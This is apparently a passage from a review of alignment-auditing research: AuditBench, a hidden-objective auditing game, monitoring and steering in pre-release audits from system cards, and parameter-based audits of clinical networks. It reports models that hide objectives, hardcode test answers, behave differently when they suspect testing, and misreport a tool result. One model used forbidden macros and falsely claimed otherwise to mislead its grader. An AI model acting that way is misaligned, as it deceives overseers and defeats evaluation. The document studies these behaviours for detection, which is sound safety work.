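| Documents | Supervised fine-tuning | From 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Supervised fine-tuning | About one point |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations | KTO | 3.8 points lower |

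Even in the first row, where white-box tools helped, text completion with generated prompts reached 86.6%. Models trained on written descriptions of their own behaviour are probably unusually easy to audit, because a tool can draw out the description itself. The two lower rows are more worrying, since an auditor does not know how a real model acquired a hidden behaviour and so can't tell which row applies.

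The white-box tools did help the investigator a lot on a few models. In one, the hidden behaviour was scepticism towards AI regulation. The investigator found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 of 16 with SAE features and 14 of 16 with an activation oracle. The SAE tool had returned features for AI governance and criticism of government, which prompted the investigator to ask about AI policy. But this was one of 12 models the researchers had used while developing their tools, so the improvement may be larger than it would be on an unfamiliar model. The investigator also found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs with each of two black-box tools.

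None of the white-box tools helped with the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers. A likely reason is that the tools were applied to generic prompts, which don't involve an Anthropic researcher, so the relevant features could be inactive at every token the tools read. When the model had to write the user's messages itself, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

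*AuditBench* has no tool that traces an output back through the network, so it provides only indirect evidence about tracing. Its results concern examining the same layer and prompts in every model. An investigator that had already got a strange reply from a model might have learned more by tracing that reply, but the benchmark does not test this.

### Evidence that the investigator could not use

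*AuditBench* also checked whether each tool's output contained useful evidence, separately from whether the investigator succeeded. Some tools produced good evidence but did not improve the results. The paper calls this the tool-to-agent gap and gives several reasons for it.

The simplest explanation is that the investigator often did not use a tool it had. It never used basic text completion in two-thirds of the runs where that tool was available. When it could write the start of the model's reply, it often chose words the model would probably have written anyway.

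A tool could also distract the investigator from a better approach. Steering a model towards honesty often produced confessions to faults it did not have, and the investigator then spent its time on those. Another tool supplied summaries of 50 conversations that an automated auditor called Petri had with the target. Investigators that read these summaries put about a third as many questions of their own to the target. For the model that put animal welfare above its users' requests, the investigator found this behaviour in 60 of 64 runs with chat alone, but in only 37 with the summaries.

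An investigator can see relevant evidence and still miss the behaviour. One model hardcoded its programs to return the answers that a set of tests expected. One of its SAE features represented the input and output formats of programming competitions, which are closely related to this behaviour, but the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and code and missed it. An attribution graph would pose a similar problem, because somebody would still have to interpret its labelled features, but it would at least connect them to a particular answer.

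A stronger investigator might narrow this gap, as *AuditBench* acknowledges. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a person who saw the feature for programming competitions might have thought of hardcoding immediately.

### The hidden-objective auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a hidden objective and had four human teams look for it without telling them what it was. Three teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench*.

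The model's objective was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a version built on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford research paper that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models. These ranged from a harmless preference for recipes containing chocolate to a harmful aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why.

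To win, an auditor has to find the common cause. If she notices that the model puts chocolate in an omelette, she still has to establish that the model represents this as a documented bias of reward models.

In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the human teams with automated investigators. The investigators succeeded when they had an SAE trained on the same data as the model, and failed when the SAE's training data left out the documents about the Oxford paper. The first SAE may therefore have helped mainly by letting them search the training data for incriminating passages. Outside auditors often have no access to that data.

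Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed this advantage. They trained an SAE and a natural language autoencoder (NLA) on generic data that contained nothing about the Oxford paper. The investigator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had no information about the original game. They varied whether it could use each tool and how much of the audited model's training data it could search.

With an NLA, the investigator could find the root cause without searching any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. The NLA also raised the investigator's success rate when all the training data was searchable. It did not help when the investigator could search only the pretraining documents, because a search for "reward model" led to the Oxford paper almost at once. The SAE did not reliably help in any condition. It had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea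 that connects them.

In a typical successful run, the investigator got the model to show a bias in conversation and then applied the NLA to the reply. The explanations described the behaviour as a known bias of reward models, most often at the token that opens the assistant's turn. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of biases found, so it mainly helped explain behaviour that conversation had already revealed. This fits the view that white-box methods work best at a later stage. However, the NLA also gave hints when the researchers had no odd behaviour to start from. They applied it to nine prompts, including a plain question about the model's hidden goal, and some explanations named the Oxford study.

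Several features of the experiment favoured the NLA. Earlier research guided the choice of layer, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not have that research. The researchers also extended the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, because they thought the earlier rules undervalued it. The NLA began as a copy of the audited model, so its parameters already held some knowledge of the Oxford paper, and its explanations might have drawn on that knowledge as well as on the activation. This matters little to someone who only wants a lead, but it weakens any claim about what the activation contained.

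### Suspicions that a model never states

Sometimes an auditor can name what she is looking for, but it never appears in the model's text. For example, a model that internally classifies a prompt as a likely test may behave better than usual without mentioning testing, which makes the test misleading.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues searched Claude Opus 4.6 for signs that it suspected it was being tested. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if the explanation of any sampled token mentioned a test. On ordinary coding sessions, this method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts, both conversations about designing tests. On 10 of 16 evaluations, it flagged more than 5% of responses, and in 7 of those 10 the model had never stated any suspicion.

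Because nobody can check these results against what the model really believed, the researchers tested the measure by making changes that should raise or lower the model's suspicion. They steered the model towards and away from directions that represent being tested, and rewrote test questions to sound like real requests. The measure generally moved as they expected, although several of the differences from rewriting were small enough to be noise. It works better for comparing two tests than for estimating how suspicious the model is, because counting any one of 50 tokens as a sign of suspicion is an arbitrary rule.

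During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without macros (short commands that stand for longer ones). It used one anyway and added a line to its script claiming that it had not. The model's text gave no reason for the line, but in the audit, NLA explanations described an attempt to mislead whoever graded the task. An auditor who read the script carefully might have caught the false claim, but would not have known its purpose.

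### The tool that returned 492

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) includes a case in which a trace changed the researchers' explanation of a behaviour. Before releasing a model, Anthropic has another Claude model hold many test conversations with it. In these conversations, Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported what a tool had returned, usually when the result was wrong or surprising.

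In one example, the user asked an arithmetic question whose answer is 491 and told the model to run code to find it. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the difference.

The first SAE features the researchers examined related to bugs and deception, which raised the possibility that the model was misreporting the result on purpose. They then computed an attribution graph for the answer. It showed two competing routes, one from an "ends in 92" feature active on the tool's output and one from an "ends in 91" feature active on the user's question. The model had worked out the answer while reading the question, before it called the tool, and this earlier result had more influence on what it wrote. Anthropic concluded that the model had repeated its own answer and was not trying to deceive.

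The features for deception were active, but on the tokens after the model had written its answer. At the token after "491", an activation oracle described a response that was about to deceive the user. When the researchers had the model continue the conversation as the user, it wrote questions such as whether the assistant was sure. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who describe the same case, found references to deception at the misreported number but not on the tokens before it. The model apparently registered the discrepancy only after producing it. An auditor who looked only at the list of active features would have seen that the model represented deception, but would probably have misidentified what caused the answer.

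The oracle and the invented user messages support the timing, but they don't test the two routes. Anthropic does not report a replacement test for this case, such as inserting activations from a question with a different answer at the point where the model worked out 491. If the reported number had changed to match, that would have been much stronger evidence. The researchers also traced only one example in detail, so the explanation may not cover every misreported result.

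Another trace was better confirmed. During training, Opus 4.6 sometimes calculated that the area of a triangle was 24 but then repeatedly wrote 48, with signs of growing frustration. A graph linked the "48" to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model read the problem, which suggested that the model had memorised the wrong answer. The training data supported this explanation, since the problem was mislabelled and training had rewarded the model for answering 48. In both cases, the researchers had noticed a strange answer before they traced it.

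### How Anthropic chooses what to examine

Most of the targets in Anthropic's pre-release audits come from methods other than tracing. For Opus 4.6, the researchers started with a list of concepts, such as deception, distress and awareness of being tested. They generated pairs of texts that differed in one of these concepts and used them to find the matching SAE features. They then monitored those features on a fraction of the training transcripts, and a Claude model filtered the results. In about 1 in 1,000 reinforcement learning transcripts, one group of features for being tested was active for reasons related to testing.

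Monitoring a named concept can reveal a connection that nobody was looking for. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that a feature for fraud and deception was active when a user asked the model to play a human character, even in a harmless exercise for call-centre staff. The researchers could not tell whether the model represented the role-play as deceptive or was evaluating whether it might be.

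Another method requires no list of concepts. The researchers compared versions of Opus 4.6 from different stages of training and inspected by hand the features whose activations had changed most. They found some changes they had intended, such as more active features for factual accuracy in tests of honesty, and nothing that particularly concerned them. The same comparison on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had revealed a large increase in awareness of being tested. In that case, the researchers found a problem without a strange answer to start from. However, suspicions of being tested had also appeared more and more often in Sonnet 4.5's text during training, so the researchers could have noticed the problem by reading it.

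To suppress a concept, the researchers obtained directions by subtracting activations on contrasting prompts. For Opus 4.5, they also listed the SAE features that best separated two sets of transcripts and reviewed them by hand. They steered at the highest strength that produced almost no broken text, and included random features for comparison. Suppressing random features also increased misaligned behaviour in the automated test conversations, though by less, so Anthropic attributes part of the effect to steering itself.

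Researchers tried four directions in Opus 4.6, each meant to represent awareness of being tested. Suppressing one moderately increased misaligned behaviour in the automated conversations, mainly by making the model more willing to cooperate with misuse. Suppressing the other three had much smaller effects. Someone who tried only one of those three might have concluded that awareness of being tested does not affect the model's behaviour.

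The system cards give reasons for the steering strength and the random comparisons, and Anthropic checked that an SAE trained on one version of Opus 4.6 still worked on others. But its description of its methods doesn't explain why it placed that SAE about two-thirds of the way through the model. An outside auditor also could not repeat a selection that depends on which features somebody found notable.

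Anthropic has continued to change its procedures. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated pipeline that flags transcripts from reinforcement learning. According to the summary, the researchers treated a concept as well supported if verbal descriptions of the activations mentioned it consistently across positions.

If a model used to select transcripts has the same blind spot as the audited model, it will miss the transcript worth tracing. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that the evaluating models come largely from the same family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The paper argues that some of the card's conclusions are stated more confidently than its methods justify, but it does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

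OpenAI's case studies by Dupre la Tour and Mossing state their selection rule more completely, but they examine models whose misbehaviour was already known, which is an easier starting point than a pre-release audit.

### Clinical networks audited from their parameters

An auditor who reads a network's parameters needs no inputs or outputs, so in principle rare behaviour is no harder to find than common behaviour. *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2026) tested this on very small networks. Each network decides whether a request for a radiotherapy plan can go to automated planning or needs a physicist. Under a written protocol, a request that meets any of four rules must go to the physicist.

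The researchers planted flaws through the training data. In some networks, one rule applied only when a second rule did, so the network could learn to ignore the first. Others learned a threshold for spinal cord dose that was wrong by 3 gray, the unit of radiation dose. The rest had a hidden trigger. When a request referred to a missing structure, they sent it to automated planning if the volume to be treated was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres.

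Claude Opus 5.5 received the protocol and the network's parameters (433 in the main networks). It had no data and could not run code. It had to say whether the network followed the protocol, describe any failure, and repair it by changing as few parameters as possible.

| Networks | Right verdicts |
|---|---|
| One rule ignored | 12 of 12 |
| Threshold shifted | 3 of 3 |
| Hidden trigger | 1 of 3 |
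| Healthy | 2 of 5, and a third when forced to answer |

Its edits removed all 16 flaws it had found, typically by changing three parameters. Fourteen of these edits caused no new errors in about 420,000 test requests.

The shifted threshold shows how parameters can reveal a flaw directly. The protocol requires a physicist if the limit set for the cord dose is below the lowest dose that the patient's anatomy allows. Let $d$ be the shortfall in gray. Some neurons in the first layer respond mainly to this shortfall, with a weight $w$ and a bias $b$, and because the inputs are in units of 10 gray, such a neuron becomes active when

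$$w\,\frac{d}{10} + b > 0, \qquad \text{that is, when } d > -\frac{10\,b}{w}$$

With $w = 2$ and $b = -0.52$, the neuron becomes active at a shortfall of 2.6 gray, but the protocol requires it to respond to any shortfall above zero. In the three flawed networks, the earliest neuron of this kind became active at 2.5 to 2.7 gray, compared with 0.03 gray or less in the other networks that had one. Opus 5.5 did this calculation itself.

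But Nusrat and Nusrat found that a short script, using simple statistics chosen for each type of flaw, could identify every ignored rule and shifted threshold that Opus 5.5 did. All these flaws were visible in single neurons. Opus 5.5's advantage was that nobody had to tell it which type of flaw to look for. The triggers, which are the closest equivalent to the ranking model's recruitment agency, probably can't be read from one neuron at a time.

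Testing the networks from outside was faster. With up to 150 requests of its own design and no access to the parameters, Opus 5.5 took two or three minutes to find the ignored rules in one network and the shifted threshold in another. It found the trigger in one of three networks, but this was not the network in which it had found the trigger from the parameters. Comparing all 21 networks in the main experiment with a coded version of the protocol took 0.4 seconds and separated the flawed networks from the healthy ones. An auditor of the ranking model has no such protocol, because nobody has written down exactly which applicants deserve an interview.

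The healthy networks were harder to judge. Opus 5.5 reached no verdict on one. It ran out of time on another, and when the researchers made it answer, it reported a flaw that did not exist. Its repair made 2,018 correct decisions wrong. Nusrat and Nusrat consider this the most important result for clinical use, since a hospital needs to know when a network is safe. Even a reliable reader of parameters could not fully establish that a network is safe, because other researchers have shown that someone can build a trigger that no efficient inspection will reveal.

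The study also accidentally tested whether an auditor finds behaviour that nobody has named. In a pilot, four networks had an unplanned flaw in addition to the planted one. When a request's only problem was a missing structure, these networks sent it to automated planning about a quarter of the time. Opus 5.5 reported the planted flaw in all four networks but missed the unplanned one each time. It may have stopped looking once it had an explanation.

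The largest network in the study had 4,801 parameters, and larger ones are likely to be much harder to read this way. Nusrat and Nusrat cite work by Takehi and colleagues on two copies of a language model with 270 million parameters, one of which had been trained to agree with its user. Another language model, GPT-6 Astra, compared the copies but could not identify which was which from their parameters alone.
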